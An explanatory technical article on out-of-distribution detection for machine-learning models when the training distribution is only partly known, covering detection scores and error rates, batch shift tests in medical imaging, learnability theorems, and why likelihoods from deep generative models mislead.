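# Out-of-distribution detection when the training distribution is only partly known

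## What is to be detected, and how much of the training distribution may be known

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the model and flags such inputs to warn people not to rely on the model's answer. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term to 2017. One of their examples is a food classifier, which should reject selfies that users upload instead of labelling them as dishes.

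Most methods need a good sample of the training inputs. People who use a model someone else built often have a poor sample or none, which makes every later step of detection less reliable.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

P denotes the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the model's training inputs came. The training set is only a finite sample from P. Q denotes the distribution of the inputs the model receives in use. An input is in-distribution if it comes from P and out-of-distribution if it comes from anything else. Nobody knows Q in advance, and it may change from week to week.

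A detector gives each input a score, which is higher the more likely the input is to be OOD, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, and the detection rate (or recall) is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Here are ten inputs to the cat-and-dog classifier, with invented scores.

| Input | Comes from | Score | Flagged at threshold 0.55 |
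|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | elsewhere | 0.95 | yes |
| Frog | elsewhere | 0.90 | yes |
| Dog in a raincoat | P | 0.80 | yes |
| Lorry | elsewhere | 0.70 | yes |
| Ship | elsewhere | 0.60 | yes |
| Blurred cat | P | 0.50 | no |
| Cat behind a curtain | P | 0.40 | no |
| Fox | elsewhere | 0.30 | no |
| Dog on a lawn | P | 0.20 | no |
| Cat on a sofa | P | 0.10 | no |

At a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags four of the five OOD inputs and one of the five in-distribution ones, so its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm but halves the detection rate to 40%. At 0.25, the detector also flags the fox, the OOD input it missed at 0.55, but it flags three of the five cats and dogs as well.

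The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, and it summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance. The table contains 25 such pairs. The aeroplane and the frog each score higher than all five in-distribution inputs, the lorry and the ship each score higher than four, and the fox scores higher than two, which gives 20 out of 25, or 0.80. Some papers reverse the direction of the score. Yang and colleagues, for instance, describe a score for normality, where low values indicate an OOD input; a minus sign converts one into the other.

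In use, the second column of the table is missing. A reference sample, a set of inputs taken to represent P, is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. Estimating the detection rate and the AUROC also requires OOD inputs, and so a guess about Q. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, formally define the goal as finding a score and a threshold such that draws from P score below the threshold and draws from Q score above it, each with probability close to one, whenever Q is sufficiently different from P. They add that no score separates the two perfectly in practice. Whether the goal can be met depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently different", as learnability results confirm.

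### Density and entropy

Many scores start from a probability. For example, a loaded die might show a six half the time and each other face one time in ten. The log-likelihood of a throw is the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, it is −0.69 for a six and −2.30 for any other face. Without the minus sign, this number measures how surprising the throw is. The die's entropy is the average surprise over its throws, which is half of 0.69 plus half of 2.30, or 1.50. A fair die has an entropy of 1.79, since every face has probability one sixth.

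Over a long run of throws, the average surprise settles near the entropy, so the entropy can serve as a reference value. Suppose someone secretly swaps in a fair die while the observer keeps computing surprise with the loaded die's probabilities. The average now settles near 2.03 instead of 1.50, and the observer can detect the swap from the difference. But the observer must know the value 1.50 beforehand, and when P is only partly known, that value is itself an estimate.

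Images and sound recordings are usually modelled as continuous measurements, for which any exact value has probability zero. Models of such data therefore give a density, the probability per unit of volume at a point. If a die is equally likely to come to rest anywhere on a tray of 400 square centimetres, the probability density is 0.0025 per square centimetre across the tray, or 25 per square metre. A density can thus exceed one, and its natural logarithm depends on the units (here −5.99 or 3.22).

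### One input, a batch, or an error

The term "OOD detection" often refers to any of three problems: deciding whether an input came from P, whether a batch of inputs came from P, or whether the model will be wrong on an input. A method can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

A single input gives little evidence of which distribution it came from, just as a six can come from either of two dice. This is true even of a rare input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that anomalies may lie in low-density regions of the training distribution, without any shift.

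A batch carries much more information than a single input. Thirty sixes in sixty throws almost rule out a fair die, though no single throw is unusual. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, give a medical example, using 130,486 images of the retina and a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. If a hospital serves mainly one subgroup of the population on which the developer validated the classifier, each of its images resembles some of the original ones, so a detector for single images has no unusual image to find. The shift can still do harm, because the classifier's sensitivity to disease that needs referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups.

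The best method tested trained a second network to tell original images from new ones, then checked whether that network did better than chance on held-out images. With 500 images from each set for training and 500 for testing, the method detected every simulated shift in image quality or in the presence of other diseases. Even with 30,000 training images, it detected a shift in patients' sex, which is not visible in a retinal image, only 79% of the time. About 150 images from each set were enough when the new images were of worse quality than any in the original data.

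Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, likewise treat the batch question as a two-sample test, with the null hypothesis that P and Q are equal. They state that their framework cannot decide whether any given input is in- or out-of-distribution. A batch test can also miss a single OOD input, because one foreign scan among a thousand ordinary ones barely changes a batch statistic. Detecting both individual OOD inputs and shifts in the whole distribution therefore requires both kinds of test. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, build a framework for radiology that covers both OOD detection and drift over time.

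Detecting OOD inputs is also different from detecting the model's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a safety monitor should reject inputs outside that scope. When they brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The classifier's errors are the same wherever one chooses to draw the line between in-distribution and OOD images in that series.

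They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the true labels, across 27 OOD datasets and two network types. Even when the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also makes errors on in-distribution images. When the OOD images were altered images of familiar classes, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

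The 7% depends heavily on the mix of inputs and could be far worse in ordinary use. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test also includes 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the classifier must get wrong, perfect OOD detection catches 94% of all errors, but with only 100 such images it catches 14%.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes a related complaint that researchers say they want to catch wrong predictions but then test whether they can detect shift. This seems a fair criticism of how monitors are graded wherever a classifier and labelled data exist. It helps less when Q is unknown, because labelled errors on past inputs are a poor guide to errors on kinds of input that nobody has collected. Some shifts are also harmless. Rabanser and colleagues suggest identifying these by labelling the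 inputs that look most typical of the new data and checking the model's accuracy on them.

### New kinds of thing and new conditions

Semantic shift introduces inputs of a new kind or class, such as the aeroplane. Covariate shift introduces familiar kinds under changed conditions or with a changed appearance. Li and colleagues give the examples of moving from handwritten to typed characters and from natural images to cartoons. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. A driving system with no category for bicycles needs a semantic detector to flag one. At night, the categories may all be familiar but performance can still drop, so the system needs a covariate detector to flag the shift.

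More formally, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes an image as produced by semantic features and covariate features, and only the semantic features determine the label. Which features count as semantic depends on the task. Snow is background in most image collections, but it is a class in ImageNet-21K, a very large labelled collection. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a definition from statistics, in which covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the probability of each label given the input. The retinal subgroup shifts seem to count as covariate shift under that definition, although no image looks new.

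Both kinds of shift take inputs outside P, so a detector of departures from P ought to flag both. Many users want only one. A cartoon cat is still a cat, and a robust classifier should simply label it. Yang and colleagues report that detection research concentrates on semantic shift, while covariate shift more often serves to test how well models generalise. Existing detectors do not respect this division of labour: according to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), they lean so heavily on covariate shift that they easily mistake familiar classes with a changed appearance for OOD. (What would count as a new kind of input for a language model is harder to say.)

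### Degrees of knowledge

"Partly known" covers very different situations. The table runs roughly from most knowledge of P to least.

| What is at hand | Where the gap does damage |
|---|---|
| A clean held-out sample from P | Very low false-alarm rates, which take a large sample to set |
| A small sample | The estimate of the entropy and the threshold, which both become noisy |
| A biased sample | The false-alarm rate, since parts of P that the sample lacks look foreign |
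| A contaminated sample | The detection rate, since foreign inputs pass as normal when one fits the detector or sets the threshold |
| The model's weights, no data | The reference values: one can compute scores but not what is normal for them |
| The model's outputs alone | The choice of score, since internal features and gradients are out of reach |
| A verbal description or a list of classes | Fitting, calibration and testing, all of which need actual inputs |

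The top row specifies "held-out" data because a model usually fits its own training inputs more closely than fresh draws from P, so a threshold set on the training inputs tends to be too low and produce more false alarms than planned. The class list in the bottom row is more useful for detecting semantic shift than covariate shift, because it is enough to recognise that an aeroplane is new but contains nothing about lighting or cameras.

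Access to the model is partly separate from knowledge of the data. Jelenić and colleagues sort methods by what each one requires. Black-box methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also need the weights and the architecture. Open-box methods need unrestricted access to the model and its training resources, which can mean the training data, a separate validation set or the chance to intervene in training. They sort methods this way because people increasingly use third-party models trained on non-public data, and comparisons that ignore these requirements hide that many methods can't be used with such models. One popular technique, measuring an input's distance from the training data in the model's internal features, is open-box.

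Other papers use these terms differently. In *Igeood* (2022), "white-box" means access to the outputs of all intermediate layers. Some of the methods under that label also fit a distribution to the training set, so Jelenić and colleagues would class them as open-box.

Users of a black-box model may still have some in-distribution data. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) addresses models that users can reach only through a remote interface. Its method alters the input in question and a similar in-distribution input in the same way, then compares how the outputs change. This requires some in-distribution inputs but not the model's weights. For large pre-trained models, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whether no examples, a few,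 or a full set are available.

### A scan reader from an outside supplier

A hospital that buys software to detect brain bleeds on CT scans is near the bottom of the table. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied one such product, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. Common ways of estimating confidence require the training data, the weights or intermediate outputs, but the researchers consider such access impractical for commercial products. They describe every FDA-cleared radiology model in clinical use as a black box.

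The buyer may get a description of the training data instead. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Example Only 1* (2024), a sample document from an industry coalition on health AI, describes a brain-bleed detector of this type. According to the card, the images came from community hospitals, academic centres, private clinics and other sites in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, and the partners' names are confidential. A hospital can infer from this description that a knee scan is out of place, but it cannot compute any reference scores from it.

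Public records seldom supply the missing information about a model's training data. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the FDA's summaries for 691 devices and found that 95.5% gave no demographic information and about half gave no sample size. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a survey of radiology products on the European market, found that most had no public information on how the developers collected their training data.

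To work around the supplier's lack of disclosure, Fang and colleagues trained five networks of their own on labelled head scans and counted how many agreed with the product's verdict. This checks for errors but doesn't determine whether a scan came from P. It also missed errors in 138 of 2,919 scans, where all five networks agreed with the product's wrong verdict. The hospital could instead use its own past scans as a reference sample and look for new scans that differ from them. The past scans would show what this hospital normally sends to the software, but they represent P only to the extent that the supplier trained on similar patients and scanners, which the hospital has to assume.

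## What must be assumed before detection is possible

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on how probable it is under the training distribution, P, and under the distribution of OOD inputs, Q. Nobody knows Q, so every detector must assume something about Q or about how far it lies from P. Even a hospital that knew P exactly would need such an assumption to recognise a foreign scan. Learning theorists have worked out which assumptions are enough, and some that look sufficient are not.

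### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a share α of the inputs comes from Q and the rest from P. Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of an input x under the two distributions, or for its probabilities if x is something like a throw of a die. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that x is OOD:

Pr(OOD given x) = αq(x) / (αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x))

Dividing through by p(x) shows that the probability that x is OOD depends only on α and the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). This probability rises with the ratio, so sorting inputs by the ratio orders them from least to most likely to be OOD, whatever α is.

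By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that flags the inputs with the highest ratios of out-of-distribution to in-distribution density has the highest detection rate. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, conclude that this ratio also gives the best possible AUROC. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that the best score is the same however a user weighs misses against false alarms, because the weighting changes only the threshold. They also note that the ratio does not depend on the model's prediction loss, which is one reason a perfect OOD detector can be poor at catching errors.

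Samples from P do not reveal q(x). Let P be the loaded die from before, which shows a six half the time, and let one throw in ten come from some other die. If the other die is fair, the probability that it produced the throw is 4% after a six and 16% after any other face. If the other die always lands on six, the probability is 18% after a six and zero after any other face. Whether a six makes the other die more or less likely therefore depends on what the other die is, and the observer cannot learn that from any number of throws of the loaded die.

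### The Q hidden in a score

A detector whose formula omits Q still implicitly assumes one. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), an early paper on flagging unfamiliar inputs to neural networks, in effect treated q(x) as a constant, as if OOD inputs were spread evenly over the input space. The ratio is then proportional to 1/p(x), so the detector flags inputs of low density, which often fails badly with images. According to *FLatS* (2023), most detectors that measure distance from the training data also assume a uniform Q. Whether Q is uniform depends on the units, since a Q that is constant over brightness is not constant over the logarithm of brightness.

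Other scores imply stranger distributions. One common detector flags inputs for which a classifier's predicted label probabilities have high entropy H(x). Zhang and Wischik show that this amounts to a likelihood-ratio test with q(x) proportional to e^H(x) times p(x). The test therefore assumes that OOD inputs are distributed like P, but with more weight on inputs about which the classifier is uncertain. This assumption does not fit an aeroplane that the cat-and-dog classifier confidently labels a dog.

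Some methods use a collection of unrelated data as a stand-in for Q, the distribution of out-of-distribution inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that several of these methods, given unlimited data, reduce to a classifier that separates the training distribution P from the stand-in. That classifier is optimal if future inputs resemble the stand-in, but isn't guaranteed to be otherwise. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise shows that different assumptions about Q lead to different ways of transforming a network's features. It therefore seems better to choose an assumption about Q deliberately than to accept whichever one a method's formula implies.

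### Why no score works against every Q

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% leaves 95% of the training distribution P unflagged. Let Q be P restricted to that 95%. Q differs from P, but the detector never flags a sample from Q. A hospital that serves only one subgroup of the patients in the training data comes close to this case.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a related result for users who know P exactly. For any score that gives many different inputs the same value, as practical scores for images do, some distributions other than P have a detection rate equal to the false-alarm rate at every threshold. On these distributions, the detector does no better than flagging inputs at random.

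For example, suppose the score is surprise under the loaded die, which takes one value for a six and a higher value for any other face. A die that lands on six half the time and on one the other half produces those two scores in the same proportions as the loaded die. Averaging the scores over more throws does not help, because the averages also have the same distribution. A score that singles out ones would detect this die but miss a die that lands on one a tenth of the time and on six otherwise. Each score has more power against some distributions and less against others, which is why Zhang and colleagues say that comparing scores is useful only once researchers have specified the family of Q that matters.

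### When P and Q overlap

A loaded die and a fair die can both show a six, so even someone who knows the odds for each will sometimes misjudge which one was thrown. Suppose the loaded die shows a six half the time. If half the throws come from each die, the best rule flags every throw except a six as coming from the fair die, and it is wrong a third of the time. If only one throw in ten comes from the fair die, the best rule is never to flag a throw.

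When distributions overlap, a wrong model of P can be more useful for detection than the right one. Surprise under the correct model has an AUROC of 0.25 against the die that always lands on six, while a model that wrongly treats six as the rarest face would score 0.75. Zhang and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing a false model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x), which makes scoring by density equivalent to scoring by the likelihood ratio.

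Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether an algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from examples of P alone. (This is a different Fang from the author of the study of brain-bleed software.) Their definitions adapt those of ordinary learning theory:

- A *domain* is a P and a Q, mixed in some proportion, and a *domain space* is the collection of domains that the algorithm must be able to handle.
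- A *hypothesis space* is the set of decision rules from which the algorithm may choose.
- The *risk* R(h) of a rule h is its expected loss on the mixture. If every mistake costs one and the only task is to tell P from Q, the risk is the probability of a mistake.

Detection is learnable if some algorithm A, given a sample S of n examples from P, satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the space, where inf R(h) is the lowest risk that rules in the hypothesis space can reach or approach, and the bound ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. This is a lenient standard. It does not count unavoidable mistakes against the algorithm, which only has to approach the best available rule.

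Even so, Fang and colleagues prove that if P and Q may be any distributions, detection is not learnable with any hypothesis space that offers more than one way to separate familiar from foreign. Learnability requires a single rule that does about as well as possible on both P and Q. A rule that never flags a throw avoids all false alarms, and one that flags every throw avoids all misses, but no rule does both when the dice overlap. The best compromise depends on α and Q, and a sample from P contains no information about either.

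AUROC, unlike risk, does not depend on α, the proportion of inputs that are OOD, but it still depends on Q. The best ranking against a fair die puts sixes last, while the best ranking against the all-sixes die puts them first, so no algorithm can approach both. Fang and colleagues prove a matching impossibility theorem for AUROC. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), knowing α in advance makes detection possible for some families of overlapping distributions.

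### When they do not overlap

One remedy is to assume that the supports of P and Q, roughly the regions where their draws can fall, are disjoint. A rule that accepts exactly the inputs in the support of P then makes no mistakes, but it may not be possible to learn that rule, or a close approximation, from a sample.

Fang and colleagues show that out-of-distribution detection is often not learnable. Their theorem applies to hypothesis spaces (sets of candidate rules) with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For rules that accept one interval on a line, the VC dimension is two. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, but not in out-of-distribution detection when every input is flagged by at least one rule and there is no limit on how many inputs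 a rule can accept.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" shows that, for fully connected neural networks, some architecture can learn detection across all pairs of non-overlapping in-distribution and out-of-distribution data if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ values. At that scale, a guarantee that holds as the sample grows without limit has little practical use.

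Garov and Chaudhuri remove the restriction on rules, so the learner may accept any set of inputs, and they let it draw as many samples as it wants before stopping. Disjoint supports are still not enough. Their proof relies on placing Q in a tiny gap in P. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and an altered version moves the probability from an interval one millionth wide to some distant point. All of Q sits on a single point inside that interval. With 1,000 draws, the chance of noticing any difference between the two versions of P is about one in a thousand, so the learner will almost always return the same rule for both.

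If that rule accepts the hidden point, the detector misses every OOD input. The gap could be anywhere, so the learner can avoid this only by rejecting most points between 0 and 1, and when P has no gap, all those rejections are false alarms. More samples don't solve this, because a larger sample can still miss a narrower gap. For any learner, there is some disjoint pair on which the expected risk is at least α(1 − α). When α is 0.1, this bound is 0.09, barely below the 0.10 risk of never raising an alarm. The construction also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 conference version of Fang and colleagues' work, since it needs only a hypothesis space of VC dimension one.

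### Assumptions that are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Both require the learner to find a rule within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if, for each ε and δ, a sample size fixed in advance suffices for every pair in the domain space. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the learner eventually stops with such a rule for each pair, but the number of draws has no upper bound across pairs.

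Suppose the training distribution P consists of an unknown number of well-separated clusters. The number of samples needed grows with the number of clusters, so no sample size chosen in advance is sure to be enough. A learner that can sample from P can keep drawing until new samples rarely fall outside the clusters it has found. A learner with only a fixed reference sample can hold part of it back to run the same check, but cannot draw more if the check fails.

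The table gives their results for inputs described by two or more numbers.

| Assumption about P and Q | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if P's support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and P or Q has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on diameter |
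| Disjoint supports, and P's support is convex | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, P's support is convex and P has a density | Yes | No, even with the limit on diameter |

Most of the positive results come from one cautious procedure or a variation on it. The procedure considers every pair of distributions P and Q that satisfies the assumptions and could have produced the sample, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the support of Q in all of them. As long as the assumptions hold, it never accepts an OOD input, but how much of P it rejects depends on what is assumed. If the supports are only assumed to be disjoint, it accepts only exact copies of sample points. If they are assumed to be separated by a gap of τ, it accepts everything within τ of a sample point.

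Smoothness means that the density is Hölder continuous, so it changes by at most C·d^γ between two points a distance d apart, for known constants C and γ. If Q is smooth and its density is zero at a point of P, little of Q lies near that point, so small regions around the sample points are nearly safe to accept. If P is smooth instead, its density must be low near Q, so the learner accepts only regions with enough sample points.

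If the support of P is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the learner can accept everything inside the sample's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the sample. This fails when nearly all of P lies on the rim of a disc, because the hull of any finite sample is a polygon and almost every new point on the rim falls outside it. Requiring P to have a density rules out this case, but P can still be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin ring near the rim, so no fixed sample size works for every such P. Convexity is also implausible for raw photographs, since the average of two photographs seldom looks like a real photograph.

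The negative entries for uniform learnability rest on a "no free lunch" theorem or a generalised form of it. In a simple example, there are 300 possible kinds of input. P is spread evenly over 200 of them, picked at random, and Q over the other 100. After 100 draws from P, a user has seen at most 100 kinds and cannot tell which of the unseen kinds belong to P and which to Q. A detector that flags all unseen kinds rejects at least half of P, while one that accepts them all misses all of Q. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a domain space contains such cases of every size, no fixed sample size brings the expected risk below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2 on all of them. When α is 0.1, this bound equals the risk of having no detector.

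A known gap alone does not prevent this, because an unbounded space can hold any number of kinds spaced 2τ apart. The second row of the table therefore needs a limit on diameter.

Fang and colleagues prove a different kind of positive result for the case in which P is among a finite list of candidates. For bounded inputs, detection is then learnable exactly when each candidate P has a single rule that is close to the best on P and on every Q that might accompany it. This could suit a user who suspects that a supplier trained on one of several known collections. Another of their results assumes that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between fixed positive limits throughout a region of finite size. Q then cannot be concentrated in a tiny gap, and P cannot have extremely thin parts that a sample would miss.

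### The price of a gap

Suppose, for example, that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that a gap of more than τ = 0.1 separates every OOD input from the support of P. A detector that accepts any input within 0.1 of a sample point and rejects the rest will catch every OOD input, so its only possible errors are false alarms.

We can bound the expected false-alarm rate by dividing the interval into ten cells of width 0.1. If a sample point falls in a cell, the detector accepts the whole cell. A cell that holds a share m of P's probability stays empty after n draws with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so it adds at most m(1 − m)ⁿ to the expected false-alarm rate. This term is small when m is large, because the cell is almost certain to contain a sample point, and also when m is very small. It is largest when m is near 1/n, where it is about 1/(2.72n). The ten cells together therefore add at most 10/(2.72n),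 and about 370 samples bring the expected false-alarm rate down to 1% or less.

That is an average over possible samples. Garov and Chaudhuri's own sample size, (M/ε)·log(M/ε) for M cells, is about 6,900 here. It keeps the false-alarm rate below 1% in at least 99 out of 100 samples of that size.

The number of cells grows rapidly with the dimension of the input. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, a cell's diagonal must be no longer than 0.1, so its sides can be only about 0.032. Each axis then needs about 32 divisions and the cube about 10¹⁵ cells. The same argument gives an upper bound of about 4 × 10¹⁶ samples when P could lie anywhere in the cube. If P lies on a flat square sheet of side one within the cube, 225 pieces cover it and about 8,300 samples are enough, even if the sheet's location is unknown and whatever the dimension of the surrounding space.

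Faults in the reference sample directly cause detection errors. If the sample omits a part of P that holds a fifth of the probability and is more than 0.1 from the rest, the false-alarm rate stays at 20% or above however large the sample grows. A single input from outside P in the sample makes the detector accept everything within 0.1 of that input.

### Does real data have such structure?

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real distributions and benchmarks have helpful properties, and because tests are closer to average cases than to the theorems' worst cases. For example, nobody deliberately places real OOD images in a gap one millionth wide. Many working detectors rely on a geometric separation between familiar and OOD data, either in the inputs themselves or in their representations inside a well-trained network. Fang and colleagues add that an existing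 nearest-neighbour detector, closely related to the covering rule above, learns under a gap of τ if inputs are bounded and the familiar classes are themselves learnable.

This is a reasonable reply to the claim that detection is hopeless, but it is weaker evidence about any particular deployment. Benchmarks often pair collections that differ in both content and style, such as handwritten digits and photographs of objects, so the gap partly reflects how researchers chose the pairs. Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether detection is feasible when familiar and foreign inputs resemble each other. Garov and Chaudhuri concede that their positive results generally fall short of explaining success across varied applications.

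They also question whether overlap matters as much as the theorems imply. A classifier gives identical inputs the same output whichever distribution they came from, so guessing the origin of an input that P could easily have produced may matter little. This seems right for single inputs, but it doesn't address harm that comes from a changed mix of familiar inputs, as with the retinal subgroups.

### Writing the assumption down

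Anyone who sets up a detector should record which assumption it depends on, specifically enough that the assumption could turn out to be wrong. A hospital might write that foreign scans lie at least a distance τ from all its usual ones, and name the measure of distance. If the distance is between internal features of a network, the assumption is also about that network, and Li and colleagues argue that distance in feature space is not the same thing as being OOD. Another hospital might write that the only foreign scans it expects are of the wrong body part or from a faulty scanner. That is a narrow class of Q, but the hospital can collect examples of it and estimate a likelihood ratio.

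In-distribution data can reveal when τ is too small, but no amount of it can reveal when τ is too large. If τ is smaller than the true gap, the detector accepts too small a region around each sample point and raises extra false alarms, which show up as soon as the hospital tests held-out scans. If τ is too large, the held-out scans pass and the false-alarm rate is low, but the detector also accepts foreign scans that are close to familiar ones.

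## Scoring inputs by density, and why high density misleads

A user who knows nothing about Q, the distribution of OOD inputs, can still flag inputs that are rare under the training distribution P. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* turned this idea into a procedure because engineers struggled to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, where novel inputs are an important source of errors. The user fits a density model p̂ to the reference sample, scores each new input x by −log p̂(x), and flags x if its score is above a threshold, such as the value that only 5% of held-out reference inputs exceed.

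Researchers long thought that a good enough density model for images and sound was out of reach (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019, *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*). Deep networks eventually supplied such models, but scoring inputs by density then failed unexpectedly, because the models gave some of their highest densities to kinds of image absent from their training data.

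### How a network supplies a log-likelihood

An *autoregressive model* such as PixelCNN goes through an image value by value and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities it gave to the actual values:

log p̂(x) = Σₜ log p̂(xₜ given x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A *normalising flow* such as Glow is an invertible function f that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, z. Training makes the lists for training images resemble draws from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is

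log p̂(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. A *variational autoencoder* assumes hidden variables behind each image. Averaging over all their possible values is infeasible, so it supplies a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. *Diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise in small steps, have an equivalent flow from which one can compute a log-likelihood too.

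Papers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p̂(x) divided by the number of values in the input (3,072 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image). A lower score means higher density.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored SVHN, photographs of house numbers. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the model's density at a typical house number is roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times its density at a typical CIFAR-10 image. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) likewise gave higher density to handwritten digits (MNIST). PixelCNN and a variational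 autoencoder behaved the same way.

The effect runs in only one direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 higher density. Averaging five separately trained models changed almost nothing, and early stopping could not have prevented the effect because it was present throughout training. Images of a single colour received the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to variance. Suppose P and Q have the same mean. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around that mean gives

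E_Q[log p̂(x)] − E_P[log p̂(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)}

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p̂ at the mean and Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariances. If log p̂ curves downwards from a peak, the data with the smaller variance gets the higher average. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and less variance in every colour channel. A plain Gaussian shows how large the effect can be. Under a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, inputs with the right mean but half the standard deviation have an average log-density 1,152 higher than real draws. The researchers also found that they could raise an image's likelihood just by greying it.

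Newer models have the same fault. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the likelihood a diffusion model assigns it, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed the effect for rectified flows, a newer, related type of model. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), likelihoods from a model trained on CIFAR-10 ranked a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, and the 150 images ranked as most out-of-distribution were all from CIFAR-10.

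### A preference for simple inputs

Serrà and colleagues later averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, and found that the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at each step towards a flat colour. Across a dozen image collections, the likelihood had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the compressed image file, so they suggest that file size alone could detect OOD images about as well as the model.

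Reversing the score does not solve the problem. It would raise their Glow model's AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.917. But the model's original score separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, so the reversed score would rank all of that noise as more familiar than any CIFAR-10 image.

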